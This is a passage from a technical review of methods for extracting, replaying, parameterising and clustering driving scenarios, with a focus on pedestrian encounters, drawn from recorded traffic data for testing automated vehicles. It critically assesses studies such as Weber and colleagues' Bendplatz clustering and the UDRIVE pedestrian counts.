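Guo and colleagues first tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where they knew which scenarios had occurred. They recorded 30 simulations containing three scenario types: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a vehicle passing a cyclist, and the pedestrian crossing. The rules detected every case with no false positives. However, the researchers had staged the scenarios themselves, so this mainly confirms that the rules work on the scenarios they were written for.

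The same rules extracted 215,090 scenarios from the Waymo data, about 50 per cent of them left turns, 12 per cent cyclist passes and 38 per cent pedestrian crossings. The researchers checked 116 at random and found no mistakes, but with a sample that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The check covered only scenarios that the rules had selected, so the number the rules missed is unknown.

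The pedestrian share comes to about 82,000 scenarios, but this does not disprove a shortage. Guo and colleagues counted a pedestrian's encounter with any vehicle the Waymo car could see, whereas the 33 scenarios at Bendplatz include only encounters between a pedestrian and the ego vehicle. Guo and colleagues also used a generous collision-course rule, as the zebra crossing shows, and the 38 per cent reflects Waymo's choice of clips.

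### What rules do well and where they fail

Anyone can read a rule and see why it selected a scenario, which is valuable in a safety case, where a reviewer has to follow the reasoning. Rules also need no labelled examples, and an engineer who disagrees with a threshold can change it and run the search again.

The results of scenario extraction depend heavily on the data. *Methodology of Driving Scenario Extraction Based on Vehicle Trajectory* (Wang and Wu, 2023) gives rules for identifying cut-ins, cut-outs and fast approaches. On nuScenes, a fleet dataset, the rules found only about 81 scenarios, and about half of the classifications were right. Precision reached 90 per cent on NGSIM, where the tracks include each vehicle's lane.

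Rules also take more work as scenarios get more complicated. Even "passing" and "overtaking" can need different conditions, as *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) points out. A group of pedestrians that splits up halfway across the road is much harder to define. *PCICF* (2025) builds a dictionary of crossing situations with several pedestrians and matches recorded crossings to its entries, which avoids writing a rule for each case. This method can handle groups that merge or split, but someone still has to build the dictionary.

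Language models now do some of this work. *RefAV* (2025) provides 10,000 plain-language queries, such as a vehicle turning left through the ego vehicle's path in the rain, for testing software that searches driving logs. Giving the task directly to a model trained on images and text worked poorly. It works better to have a language model translate the query into a program built from ready-made functions. AutoMine also runs that program on real logs and uses the output to correct the program's mistakes. This saves a lot of labour, and people can still inspect the program.

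But somebody still has to think of the query, and few people would have thought to search for the illegal U-turns in Aachen. Clustering groups recordings by similarity and needs no query.

### Replaying the recording

The simplest way to turn an extracted scenario into a test is to replay it. A simulator moves the other road users along their recorded paths and puts the system under test in place of the recorded car.

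Schachner, Kirillova and colleagues, in *Observation-Based Pedestrian Scenario Extraction for Virtual Testing*, turned recordings of a T-junction on a university campus in Graz, Austria, into test scenarios. A camera about 5 metres above the road filmed pedestrians and vehicles, software reconstructed their paths, and a converter wrote them into openSCENARIO, a standard file format for describing traffic in simulators. The average position error for a pedestrian was 0.9 metres, which is about half the width of a car and enough to turn a hit into a miss. Part of that error arose because the reference instrument sat on a trolley beside the person. For a marker on the trolley itself, the error was 0.2 metres.

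In the Graz simulation, the pedestrian must be at each recorded position at the recorded time, whatever the vehicle does. If the recorded pedestrian waited at the kerb for a car to pass, the replayed pedestrian also waits, even when the tested vehicle stops to let them cross. The replayed pedestrian then steps out at the recorded moment, possibly just as the vehicle moves off again. A real person would have crossed earlier or waved the car on.

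The error is large for vehicles too. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving programs through reconstructed city scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that followed its recorded paths but braked when something blocked it. Collisions that were not the tested program's fault occurred in 195 of 656 runs with replayed traffic and in 9 with reacting traffic. Almost all of the replay collisions were recorded cars driving into the back of the tested vehicle, usually when it had not braked hard.

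Collisions that were the tested program's fault rose from 113 to 139 when the traffic reacted. Li and colleagues conclude that replay also hides some of a program's own errors, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. They also did not check whether their reacting traffic behaves like real drivers.

Some researchers still prefer replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reacting traffic for training but replay for evaluation, because a replayed test is the same every time and a fault in the model of the other drivers cannot affect the score. Replay is reasonable while the tested vehicle stays close to the recorded path, but less so the further it departs. Simulated traffic can react to the vehicle instead, but in *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), the traffic models that matched recorded driving most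 closely did not always react best to a vehicle that departs from the recording. Simulating pedestrians who react raises further problems.

### One recording, two systems

Even if everyone in the simulation reacted perfectly, the same recording could be a good test for one system and useless for another. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a lane change. The ego vehicle is behind another car on a two-lane highway and moves into a gap between two cars in the next lane. The test is meant to check whether it keeps a safe distance from the cars around it.

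One version of the software changes lanes too close to one of the cars, so the test has found a fault. A second version keeps larger distances and stays in its lane because the gap is too small for it, so the test provides no information about how this version changes lanes. To find out, an engineer would have to widen the gap until the software changes lanes.

A recorded near miss with a pedestrian is a demanding test for a vehicle that keeps its speed, but a cautious vehicle that slows for anyone near the kerb may never get into that situation.

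Hauer and colleagues conclude that engineers must generate new tests for every version of a system and choose values at the extremes of each scenario type, where failures are more likely. They argue against choosing values at random because random tests within each scenario type are not generally better than random tests from all traffic. But two systems tested this way face different tests, which makes it harder for a regulator to compare them.

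### From many crossings to one logical scenario

To generate new cases, engineers combine many recorded events of the same type into one logical scenario and draw new parameter values from it. A simple scenario of a pedestrian crossing the road needs only three parameters: the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the gap, which is how many seconds away the vehicle is when the pedestrian steps out.

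*Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) measures the gap as the time from the pedestrian's first step onto the road until the front of the vehicle passes them. This works if the driver keeps going, but if the driver stops, it includes the time spent braking and waiting. At the zebra crossing above, a driver who takes four seconds to stop and then waits for three would produce a gap of more than seven seconds, although the car was only 2.5 seconds away when the pedestrian set off. For a test, it is better to define the gap as the vehicle's distance divided by its speed when the pedestrian steps out, because that value does not depend on what the driver did next.

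The next step is to describe how often each value occurs. Some tools give only ranges. Foretellix's *Crossing VRU family base*, the documentation for a ready-made crossing scenario, lets the vehicle start at 0 to 150 kilometres per hour and the pedestrians at 0 to 15. Sampling evenly from those ranges would produce as many pedestrians running at 14 kilometres per hour as walking at 5.

With recordings, engineers can fit a probability distribution instead. Chen and colleagues did this with their mixture of bell curves, stopping at ten because more improved the fit only slightly. Another method, kernel density estimation, makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages them:

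f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

Here n is the number of recorded events, x₁ to xₙ are their values, and K is the small bell curve. If K is very narrow, new cases are little more than copies of the recordings, and if it is very wide, they include behaviour that nobody in the recordings showed. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) uses this method to produce test cases.

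The three parameters must be fitted jointly, because pedestrians decide when and how fast to cross based on the traffic. According to the research reviewed in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, pedestrians are more likely to cross when the gap is longer, and some studies found that for the same gap in seconds, they are more likely to cross in front of faster vehicles.

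A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the average walking speed is 1.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average gap is 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between them is −0.5, so that people hurry when the gap is short. If both follow bell curves, the expected walking speed for a given gap is:

1.5 + (−0.5) × (0.3 / 1.5) × (gap − 5)

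For a 3-second gap this gives a mean walking speed of 1.7 metres per second, and the standard deviation falls to 0.26. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second or slower would appear in about 0.4 per cent of 3-second gaps. An engineer who drew walking speed and gap separately would get such a pedestrian in about 5 per cent of 3-second gaps, more than ten times as often.

The pedestrian's speed also changes the outcome of the test. If the middle of the vehicle's path is 4.5 metres from the kerb and the vehicle does not brake, a pedestrian walking at 1.7 metres per second is directly in front of it after three seconds. The slower pedestrian is still 1.5 metres short of the middle, and the vehicle just misses them. Chen and colleagues applied the same calculation, with more variables, to each of their ten bell curves, then reweighted the curves to suit the approaching vehicle's speed and distance.

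Engineers should then check that the generated cases resemble the recorded ones. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) proposes a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The score accounts for both realism and variety. It worked for cut-ins and for vehicles braking ahead, but the researchers left scenarios with several road users to future work.

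Most tests are uneventful even when their scenarios are sampled from a distribution that matches the recordings. In Chen and colleagues' 50 simulated encounters, the automated strategy took about 70 per cent as long as the human strategy and never hit anyone. But 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent, which would be far too high on a real street. Testers can sample dangerous cases more often and correct for it afterwards, or they can look for dangerous values in crash records.

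### Joining crash records to recordings

Recordings contain measured movements but few serious crashes, while police records describe crashes only through codes and descriptions. To combine the two for turns at intersections, Ali and colleagues had to define these turns separately for the national crash data and the SHRP 2 recordings.

In the crash records, turns were identified from the codes for the type of junction and for what the vehicle was doing before the crash. The continuous recordings have no such codes, so an algorithm detected changes in the car's heading and used a digital map to check that the car had passed through a junction. It found more than 2.1 million turns.

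Researchers could then compare how common the scenario is at each level of severity. In SHRP 2, turns at intersections made up 2.3 per cent of the random samples of ordinary driving, 12.7 per cent of near-crashes and 19.4 per cent of crashes. In the national data, they accounted for 27.3 per cent of vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to the police, but only 13.3 per cent of vehicles in fatal ones. Per 100 million miles, about 89 vehicles were in a non-fatal crash of this type and 0.15 in a fatal one. A tester who had only the recordings would see that turns are risky, but not that they account for a smaller share of fatal crashes than of non-fatal ones.

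Finally, recordings can supply movements that are missing from crash records. Ali and colleagues measured how sharply and how fast people turned, and suggest using the distributions of these measurements when building a simulation from a crash record. This assumes that people who crashed had been driving much like people who did not.

That assumption looks doubtful for pedestrians. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues) compares ordinary traffic measured at one crossing in Norway and one in Sweden with 471 reconstructed German crashes in which a pedestrian crossed straight in front of a car.

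| Average speed, two seconds before the collision or the crossing | Vehicle (km/h) | Pedestrian (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, pedestrian from the right | 37.4 | 7.0 |
| Crashes, pedestrian from the left | 43.8 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary traffic, Viken, Norway (limit 50 km/h) | 24.0 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary traffic, Stockholm (limit 30 km/h) | 16.2 | 4.7 |

A car at 37 kilometres per hour needs about 2.4 times the braking distance of a car at 24. Tests that took their pedestrian positions from crashes and their speeds from everyday traffic would therefore be much too easy. Some of the speed difference may arise because the two crossings are in different countries from the crashes and because the traffic measurements include every passing vehicle.

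Differences between the crash sources also make them hard to combine. In the German data, 62 per cent of these crashes happened away from a designated crossing, compared with 34 per cent in a Swedish insurance database. The two sources classify conflicts differently. An engineer who merges them has to decide how much of the gap comes from how people cross the road in each country and how much from how each database was compiled.

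## How does clustering group recorded scenarios into types?

With clustering, an algorithm groups the recordings first, and people look at the groups afterwards to decide what type of scenario each one represents.

In industry, experts usually write the list of scenario types. Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2020) argue for clustering in *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* because experts may overlook some types and their mental models of traffic may be inadequate. Ries makes a similar point about experts' cognitive biases in *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, a doctoral thesis defended in Karlsruhe in October 2024.

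Once people have named the clusters, the names can serve as labels for training software that classifies new recordings. The size of a cluster also gives an estimate of how common its type is, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the cluster matches the real type. At Bendplatz, 130 of the 369 ego-to-vehicle scenarios had one car following another. If a cluster contained exactly those 130, the type's estimated occurrence probability (its share of all the recorded scenarios) would be 35 per cent. If the cluster also contained 40 turning cars, the estimate would be too high, at 46 per cent.

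### Turning traffic into comparable numbers

Most clustering algorithms need the same number of values for every item they compare, but traffic recordings vary in length and in the number of road users. An encounter can last four seconds or twelve and involve two road users or seven. Most of Weber and colleagues' pipeline is designed to solve this problem.

They first discarded traffic with no encounters between road users. Their software treats each recorded car in turn as the ego vehicle and compares its path with those of the other road users at the intersection. It keeps a pair if the two paths, measured from centre to centre, come within 1 metre of each other. The two road users can reach that point at different times, and would collide if they reached it together.

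The software also drops any pair with a post-encroachment time (PET) above 3 seconds. PET is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. This limit is fairly generous, since a car travelling at 8 metres per second could still be 24 metres away when the pedestrian leaves its path. If a car has several such encounters on its way through the intersection, the software cuts its track into several scenarios. Weber and colleagues set both limits using their own judgement and earlier literature, and warn that the choice strongly affects the results.

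The next step removes duplicate information. The inD tracks describe each road user with eleven quantities: two coordinates, the heading, four velocity components and four acceleration components. Velocity and acceleration each appear twice, once along the map's axes and once along and across the road user's own direction. For a car that drives exactly along the map's x-axis, the two versions of its velocity are identical.

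Principal feature analysis finds such overlaps. It puts all the quantities on a common scale, calculates how they vary together, and derives the principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most. It keeps enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variation. Each quantity has weights that show how much it contributes to each component, and quantities with similar weights carry similar information. The method therefore groups quantities with similar weights and keeps one from each group. At Bendplatz, this left seven quantities: the two coordinates, the heading, and the velocity and acceleration along each map axis.

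The software then represents each scenario by one moment, the key frame, when either the ego vehicle or the challenger was turning fastest. This rule suits turning cars. When both cars drive straight, the choice may depend on small wobbles in the tracks. A pedestrian can turn on the spot much faster than a car can steer, so in a pedestrian encounter the key frame may be when the pedestrian turned, even if the pedestrian and the car were closest at another time.

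The software lays a 32-by-32-metre grid of 1-metre cells around the ego vehicle at the key frame and fills it in five times. One copy records occupancy, which covers the paths of the ego vehicle and the nearest challenger, plus the cells that other road users occupied at the key frame. The other four contain velocity and acceleration in each of the two directions, relative to the ego vehicle. Every scenario becomes 5 × 32 × 32 = 5,120 numbers, regardless of how long it lasted or how many people it involved.

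The grid turns with the ego vehicle, so a left turn from the north looks much like a left turn from the west, and the method needs no road map. This is an advantage over rules written for a single intersection. But the grid omits anything outside its square, which is small for faster traffic. A car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses it in 2.3 seconds.

Finally, principal component analysis replaces the 5,120 numbers with a shorter list that preserves 99 per cent of their variation. Each new number is a mixture of the old ones and has no physical meaning. Filling the grid earlier required real speeds and positions, but a clustering algorithm only has to measure how far apart two scenarios are.

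### Three ways to form groups

Weber and colleagues compared three common algorithms. A made-up example of six crossings shows how the algorithms differ. The only data for each crossing is the time gap between the pedestrian and the car, and the six gaps are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 4.0, 4.4 and 9.0 seconds.

**K-means** requires the number of clusters to be chosen in advance. It places that many centres, assigns every scenario to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its scenarios, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result can depend on where the centres start. Starting two centres at 1.0 and 9.0 seconds puts the 9-second crossing in its own cluster, while starting them at 1.0 and 4.0 seconds groups it with the 4.0- and 4.4-second crossings.

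**Hierarchical agglomerative clustering** starts with every scenario as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. Weber and colleagues used Ward's criterion, which chooses the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. In the example, it joins 1.0 and 1.2, then 4.0 and 4.4, and then adds 1.5 to the first pair. The user can stop at any point, and stopping here leaves three clusters, one containing only the 9-second crossing.

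**DBSCAN** links scenarios in dense regions, defined by a radius and a minimum number of neighbours that the user sets, and treats the rest as noise. With a radius of half a second and a minimum of one neighbour, it finds the same two groups and leaves out the 9-second crossing. Leaving it out is sensible if the value is a measurement error, but unhelpful if the tester is looking for rare events.

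Hierarchical clustering did best at Bendplatz for every number of clusters tested. K-means came close at some settings, and DBSCAN was much worse. Weber and colleagues note that the best algorithm depends on the data, so they don't treat this as a general ranking.

### The clusters at Bendplatz

Weber and colleagues measured how good the clusters were by comparing them with labels from an elaborate set of rules written specifically for Bendplatz. The rules give every ego-to-vehicle scenario one of ten labels. "Follow" means that one car drives behind another, and "branch" means that one car stays in its lane while the other turns. Outliers, such as the illegal U-turns, get the label "special".

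The accuracy measure finds the most frequent label in each cluster, counts the scenarios that carry it, adds up these counts and divides by the total:

accuracy = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / n

Here k is the number of clusters, m₁ to mₖ are the counts for each cluster, and n is the number of scenarios, 369 in this case.

| Clusters | Accuracy | Scenarios that match their cluster's main label | Average cluster size |
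|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 130 | 369 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 281 | 18 |
| 41 | 0.84 | about 310 | 9 |

Weber and colleagues suggest using at least five clusters, because accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points between four clusters and five. Accuracy levels off from 41 clusters, which they treat as a reasonable upper limit. Each cluster could become one functional scenario in a test catalogue, so more clusters mean more testing. Going from 20 clusters to 41 makes about 29 more scenarios match the labels and adds 21 types to the catalogue.

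Accuracy is 0.76 overall with 20 clusters and varies widely between them. Nine clusters contain only one label each, but together they hold just 79 of the 369 scenarios. Another contains 48 branch scenarios and one follow scenario. A cluster of 26 scenarios has an accuracy of 0.35 because it mixes cars that follow one another with cars that turn. These two types separate almost completely with 32 clusters.

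A tester who used the 20 clusters would therefore find that some contain a single type of scenario and others mix several. An occurrence probability calculated from the cluster of 26 would not describe any recognisable type of event.

### How far to trust the accuracy figure

Accuracy tends to rise as clusters are added, whether or not the extra clusters mean anything. For example, a cluster of six follow and four branch scenarios contributes 6 to the sum. Splitting it into two halves, each with three follow and two branch scenarios, doesn't separate the types any better, but the halves still contribute 3 + 3 = 6. Other splits can contribute more, and none can contribute less. With 369 clusters of one scenario each, accuracy would be 100 per cent.

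Hierarchical clustering only splits or merges existing clusters, so its accuracy never falls as the number of clusters grows. K-means starts afresh for each number of clusters, so its accuracy sometimes drops. The number of clusters at which accuracy levels off is more informative than the accuracy reached, but it too depends on the labels.

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not ground truth. The rules can misclassify a scenario, and then a correct cluster counts as wrong or a wrong one as correct. A more basic problem is that accuracy measures agreement with a list of types written in advance, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary. If a cluster brought together a new type that cut across the ten labels, accuracy would go down. The U-turns don't test this, because the rules had already set them aside as "special".

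The figure is probably also somewhat optimistic, because Weber and colleagues chose the algorithm and merging criterion by accuracy on the same 369 scenarios they used to calculate it. They also ran the earlier steps on other intersections, but the clustering results come only from Bendplatz.

They also checked the clusters visually, by drawing each cluster's trajectories on an aerial image of the intersection and judging whether the scenarios belonged together. This catches absurd clusters well and works where nobody has written reference rules. However, the person looking at the image decides what counts as similar, so the check still depends on an expert's idea of traffic.

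The silhouette is a measure that needs no labels. For each scenario, it compares the average distance a to the other members of its own cluster with the average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Among the six crossings in the example, the one with a gap of 1.5 seconds differs by an average of 0.4 seconds from the others in its group and 2.7 seconds from the two crossings with gaps of 4.0 and 4.4 seconds. Its silhouette is (2.7 − 0.4) / 2.7 = 0.85. Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters.

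Watanabe, Malý and colleagues used the average silhouette to choose the number of clusters for 973 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 in *Methodology of Scenario Clustering for Predictive Safety Functions*. On the scale they adopt, an average of 0.25 or less means no substantial structure, and 0.26 to 0.50 means a weak structure that could be artificial. Such a scale is useful because a clustering algorithm returns clusters even from data that contain none.

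A high silhouette score only shows that the clusters are distinct in the chosen variables. Watanabe and colleagues used their own knowledge to choose eight variables, including traffic density, the driver's reaction and the speed before the event, and they warn that one unnecessary variable can change the result considerably. One of their two algorithms is based on k-medoids, which is similar to K-means but uses a real scenario as the centre of each cluster instead of a calculated average. A tester can replay that scenario, whereas an average may describe an encounter that never happened.

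### Letting a neural network choose the features

Newer methods use a neural network to choose the features. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied a neural network called a clustering vector-quantised variational autoencoder (CVQ-VAE) to the highD motorway recordings. Its encoder compresses three seconds of movement by up to nine vehicles into 64 numbers, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the movement from them.

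Between the encoder and the decoder is a codebook, a list of typical 64-number descriptions. The network replaces each compressed scenario with the nearest entry, and the decoder reconstructs the scenario from that entry alone. Training adjusts the whole system to make the reconstructions as close as possible to the originals. Scenarios that share an entry form a cluster, and the decoder can draw a typical scenario for each cluster.

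In an earlier network of this kind, only 49 of 60 entries ended up with any scenarios. The CVQ-VAE moves rarely used entries towards nearby data during training. Its smallest version used all 64 entries, the next used all 128, and the largest used 253 of 256.

To check whether a category was consistent, Roßberg and colleagues looked at whether the vehicle of interest next stayed in its lane, moved left or moved right. They trained the network to predict this and calculated the entropy of its predictions for each category, which is 0 if one outcome has all the probability and 1.585 if all three are equally likely. On scenarios not used in training, the average was 0.56 with 64 categories, 0.53 with 128 and 0.35 with 256. Because the calculation uses the network's own predictions, entropy would also be low if the network assigned a high probability to the wrong outcome.

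More categories also made the reconstructions more accurate, but they didn't help the network predict the next manoeuvre, which it did correctly in 85 to 90 per cent of cases in every version. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that no reliable measure yet exists for the right number of categories. Weber and colleagues faced the same problem at Bendplatz. The number matters in practice because it affects how much data a developer needs before calling the catalogue complete.

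In all three versions, the network's reconstruction error was more than ten times higher on unseen scenarios than on its training data, which suggests that it had learned that data too closely. Roßberg and colleagues also selected roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenarios without a lane change. Motorway drivers mostly stay in their lane, so the size of a category does not show how common it is on the road.

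### Putting expert knowledge back

A follow-up study a year later, *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt clusters learned from data alone. Its method starts a new scenario whenever the ego vehicle's behaviour changes. A driver who follows the same car for a minute while others overtake stays in a single scenario, but a new one begins if an overtaking car cuts in and the driver has to brake.

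They detected these changes with rules, for example an acceleration above 0.2 metres per second squared that lasts four seconds, or one above 0.4 that lasts one second. To test the rules, they marked 119 changes by hand in the tracks of 100 vehicles. The rules found 109 of them and raised 38 false alarms. A CVQ-VAE that signalled a change whenever a vehicle's cluster changed found 86 and raised 199 false alarms. The rules were clearly better at finding where a scenario begins, at least on a dataset of this size.

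For pedestrian encounters, this definition has the same drawback as the SHRP 2 triggers. If only the pedestrian reacts, the ego vehicle's behaviour doesn't change and no new scenario begins.

Roßberg and colleagues then sorted 16,768 lane-change scenarios into 64 clusters and tested whether the clusters depended on irrelevant details. They took 50 scenarios and added to each a distant vehicle that did not affect the ego vehicle. If the clusters reflected only relevant details, each altered scenario would have stayed in its original cluster.

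When the network was trained only on the recorded movements, 7 per cent of the altered scenarios stayed in their cluster. The share rose to 57 per cent after the researchers also trained the network to predict, from its compressed description, the type of behaviour change and how strongly each surrounding vehicle affected the ego vehicle, according to a formula from crowd research. K-means and hierarchical clustering, applied to the same network's compressed descriptions, reached only 18 and 25 per cent even with this extra training.

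| Method | Same cluster after adding an irrelevant vehicle, without expert knowledge | With expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| CVQ-VAE codebook | 7% | 57% |
| K-means | 9% | 18% |
| Hierarchical clustering | 7% | 25% |

This test is more informative than accuracy or silhouette because it checks directly for a fault that would matter to a tester. Even in the best result, one irrelevant car moved more than four in ten scenarios to a different type. The same test would be worth running on Weber and colleagues' grids, which include every road user within the 32-metre square, relevant or not.

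Other recent results on learned features are mixed. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) clustered collisions in one-way traffic with a purity of 0.99 using a network's compressed description of the data, compared with 0.58 using the raw data. Purity is calculated the same way as Weber and colleagues' accuracy. But there were only three collision types, all known in advance, so the study shows that a network can separate known types but gives little evidence that it can find new ones.

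*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) grouped driving videos by their written captions. Clusters based on a learned representation of the text had no coherent driving characteristics. Weighted word counts, a much older technique, gave six clusters that were more coherent and easier to interpret.

People have to interpret the clusters whichever method produces them. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports 27 clusters in a learned representation of cut-ins, which the researchers sorted by hand into four broad groups, including turns by the ego vehicle and merging or starting up. They also found that two separately collected sets of events, one monthly and one yearly, were distributed similarly across the clusters. Such agreement is good evidence that the clusters capture something that recurs in traffic,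 and checking it requires no reference labels.

### Clustering city traffic with pedestrians

The learned clusters of driving recordings described so far all concern vehicles. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025) uses 25,000 city scenarios from the Boston part of nuPlan, one of the fleet datasets. It checks its results against ten nuPlan labels, including "near pedestrian on crosswalk".

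They represented each scenario as a graph, in which points stand for road users or road segments, and links stand for relations such as "in front of", "on this road segment" or "must yield". A neural network compressed each graph into 128 numbers. It was trained without labels to give similar numbers to slightly altered copies of the same scenario. The graph can represent any number of road users over any length of time, so this approach doesn't need a key frame or a fixed square around the ego vehicle.

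They clustered the scenarios with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, and varied the minimum cluster size. They calculated accuracy much as Weber and colleagues did. With a minimum of five scenarios, accuracy was 0.83, but the 1,724 clusters were too many for a test catalogue. With a minimum of 25, they got a manageable 74 clusters, but accuracy fell to 0.44.

These figures overstate how well the clusters match the labels, because they exclude the scenarios that the algorithm left out of every cluster, 37 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. With 74 clusters, only about one scenario in eight both belonged to a cluster and carried that cluster's main label. The figures are also higher because a nuPlan scenario can have several labels, and only one had to match.

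Mütsch and colleagues interpret the unclustered scenarios as normal driving without distinctive features. That may be true of most of them, but an algorithm that looks for dense regions also leaves out rare events, which could easily include an unusual encounter with a pedestrian. The paper illustrates clusters of left turns, stops at traffic lights and driving along a straight road, and gives no separate result for pedestrians.

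Their method also worked less well in other cities. A simple classifier given only the 128 numbers predicted the correct label for 60 per cent of scenarios in Boston, 48 per cent in Pittsburgh and 34 per cent in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A developer would probably have to retrain the network for each new area.

Ries tested clustering on pedestrians more directly, using simulated encounters whose types were known. The method compares two recordings in three steps. It checks that both contain the same number of road users of each type, then that the two ego vehicles followed similar paths, and finally that each road user in one recording can be paired with a similar one in the other.

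Ries compared paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that slow and fast versions of the same movement line up. A new recording joins the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough. The user sets a limit on the average distance between paths, and this limit determines the number of clusters.

The test used 149 simulated runs based on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates car safety. In 105 of them a pedestrian crossed in front of or behind the car, and in 44 the car turned across the path of an oncoming cyclist. Ries varied the car's speed and the moment when the pedestrian or cyclist set off, and defined nine correct types, such as a pedestrian crossing from the right before the car arrives.

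Ries clustered the runs 1,089 times with different limits and scored each result with the V-measure, which falls when a cluster mixes types or a type is spread over several clusters. Unlike accuracy, the V-measure does not automatically improve as clusters are added. The best score was 0.966 out of 1, with a limit of 4 metres for the paths of the pedestrians and cyclists. With both limits at zero, every run became its own cluster, and with very loose limits there were only four clusters.

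The result shows that path comparison can separate pedestrian crossings by direction and by who goes first. But Ries found the best limits by comparing the clusters with the correct answers, which nobody has for real recordings. Each run also contained only one other road user, and the simulated pedestrians varied only in when they set off. At a busy crossing, the rule about equal numbers could separate two otherwise identical recordings because of one extra pedestrian, unless an earlier step had removed that person from the data.

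*PCICF* classifies crossings using a dictionary of types instead of clustering them. Its software converts the pedestrians' movements into a barcode-like pattern and finds the closest entry. This works with few recordings because the types already exist, but if a crossing resembled nothing in the dictionary, a person would have to recognise it as new.

Weber and colleagues applied their pipeline to the 33 real encounters between cars and pedestrians at Bendplatz. They had no reference labels for these encounters, and their evidence for the clustering is a plot of trajectories from one cluster, which look similar to one another.

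## Why are encounters with pedestrians so few in the data?

At the Bendplatz intersection there was about one pedestrian or cyclist for every two vehicles, yet Weber and colleagues had only 33 ego-to-pedestrian scenarios to cluster, compared with 369 ego-to-vehicle scenarios. Many people walked through the intersection, but very few crossed a car's path within a few seconds of the car.

How common pedestrians seem in a dataset depends on what researchers count. They can count everyone the sensors detect, only people who reach the same point as the ego vehicle at nearly the same time, or only conflicts, where somebody has to brake, swerve or step back to avoid a collision.

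### Three counts from the same driving

In the British and French part of UDRIVE, Mobileye sensors raised an alert when a pedestrian was in the driver's field of view, whether or not the vehicle and the pedestrian were on a collision course. They raised a separate collision warning when the time to collision fell below two seconds. Jansen and colleagues counted 10,577 pedestrian alerts and 470 collision warnings in 9,164 hours of driving. Reviewers watched the video of the 410 warnings that had location data and classed 67 as safety-critical, meaning that the driver or the pedestrian had to act to avoid a crash.

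The sensor could detect pedestrians only in daylight, which left 6,759 hours. Over that time it raised about three pedestrian alerts every two hours and one collision warning every 14 hours. A safety-critical event happened about once every 100 hours.

| Study | Driving examined | Pedestrians in view | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car Study | 100 cars for about a year each | – | 6 near-crashes |
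| SHRP 2 | About 35 million miles | – | 162 crashes and near-crashes |
| Indianapolis, interim count | About 15,000 hours | 9,097 videos | 773 potential conflicts |
| Indianapolis, fuller count | Nearly 19,000 hours | – | More than 1,600 potential conflicts |
| UDRIVE, Britain and France | 6,759 daylight hours | 10,577 alerts | 67 safety-critical events |

Each study defines a conflict differently, so the rates are hard to compare. The 162 pedestrian events examined in SHRP 2 are just under 4 per cent of its crashes and near-crashes. If those were all the pedestrian events the study found, there was one for roughly every 200,000 miles of driving. UDRIVE had one safety-critical event for every 3,700 miles. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams searched for events, though people in Britain and France may also walk more than Americans.

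Varotto, Srinivasan Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence driver behaviour characteristics when pedestrians cross the road*, went back to the UDRIVE warnings and kept 69 cases in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car going straight ahead. In 48 of them, the car came within 1.5 seconds of the pedestrian's crossing point, a margin researchers commonly treat as safety-critical. But most drivers braked gently, with a median peak deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. Only one driver, who had not been looking towards the pedestrian, exceeded SHRP 2's hard-braking trigger of about 6.4, reaching 6.49. A search using that trigger alone would have missed the other 68 cases.

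The count can also vary widely within one study. Du and colleagues reported 773 potential conflicts in about 15,000 hours of Indianapolis video, or one every 19 hours. The fuller count, from about 19,000 hours, gives one every 12 hours. If both counts were right and followed the same rules, the extra 4,000 hours would have to contain a conflict about every five hours. It seems more likely that reviewers changed how they searched or classified the videos.

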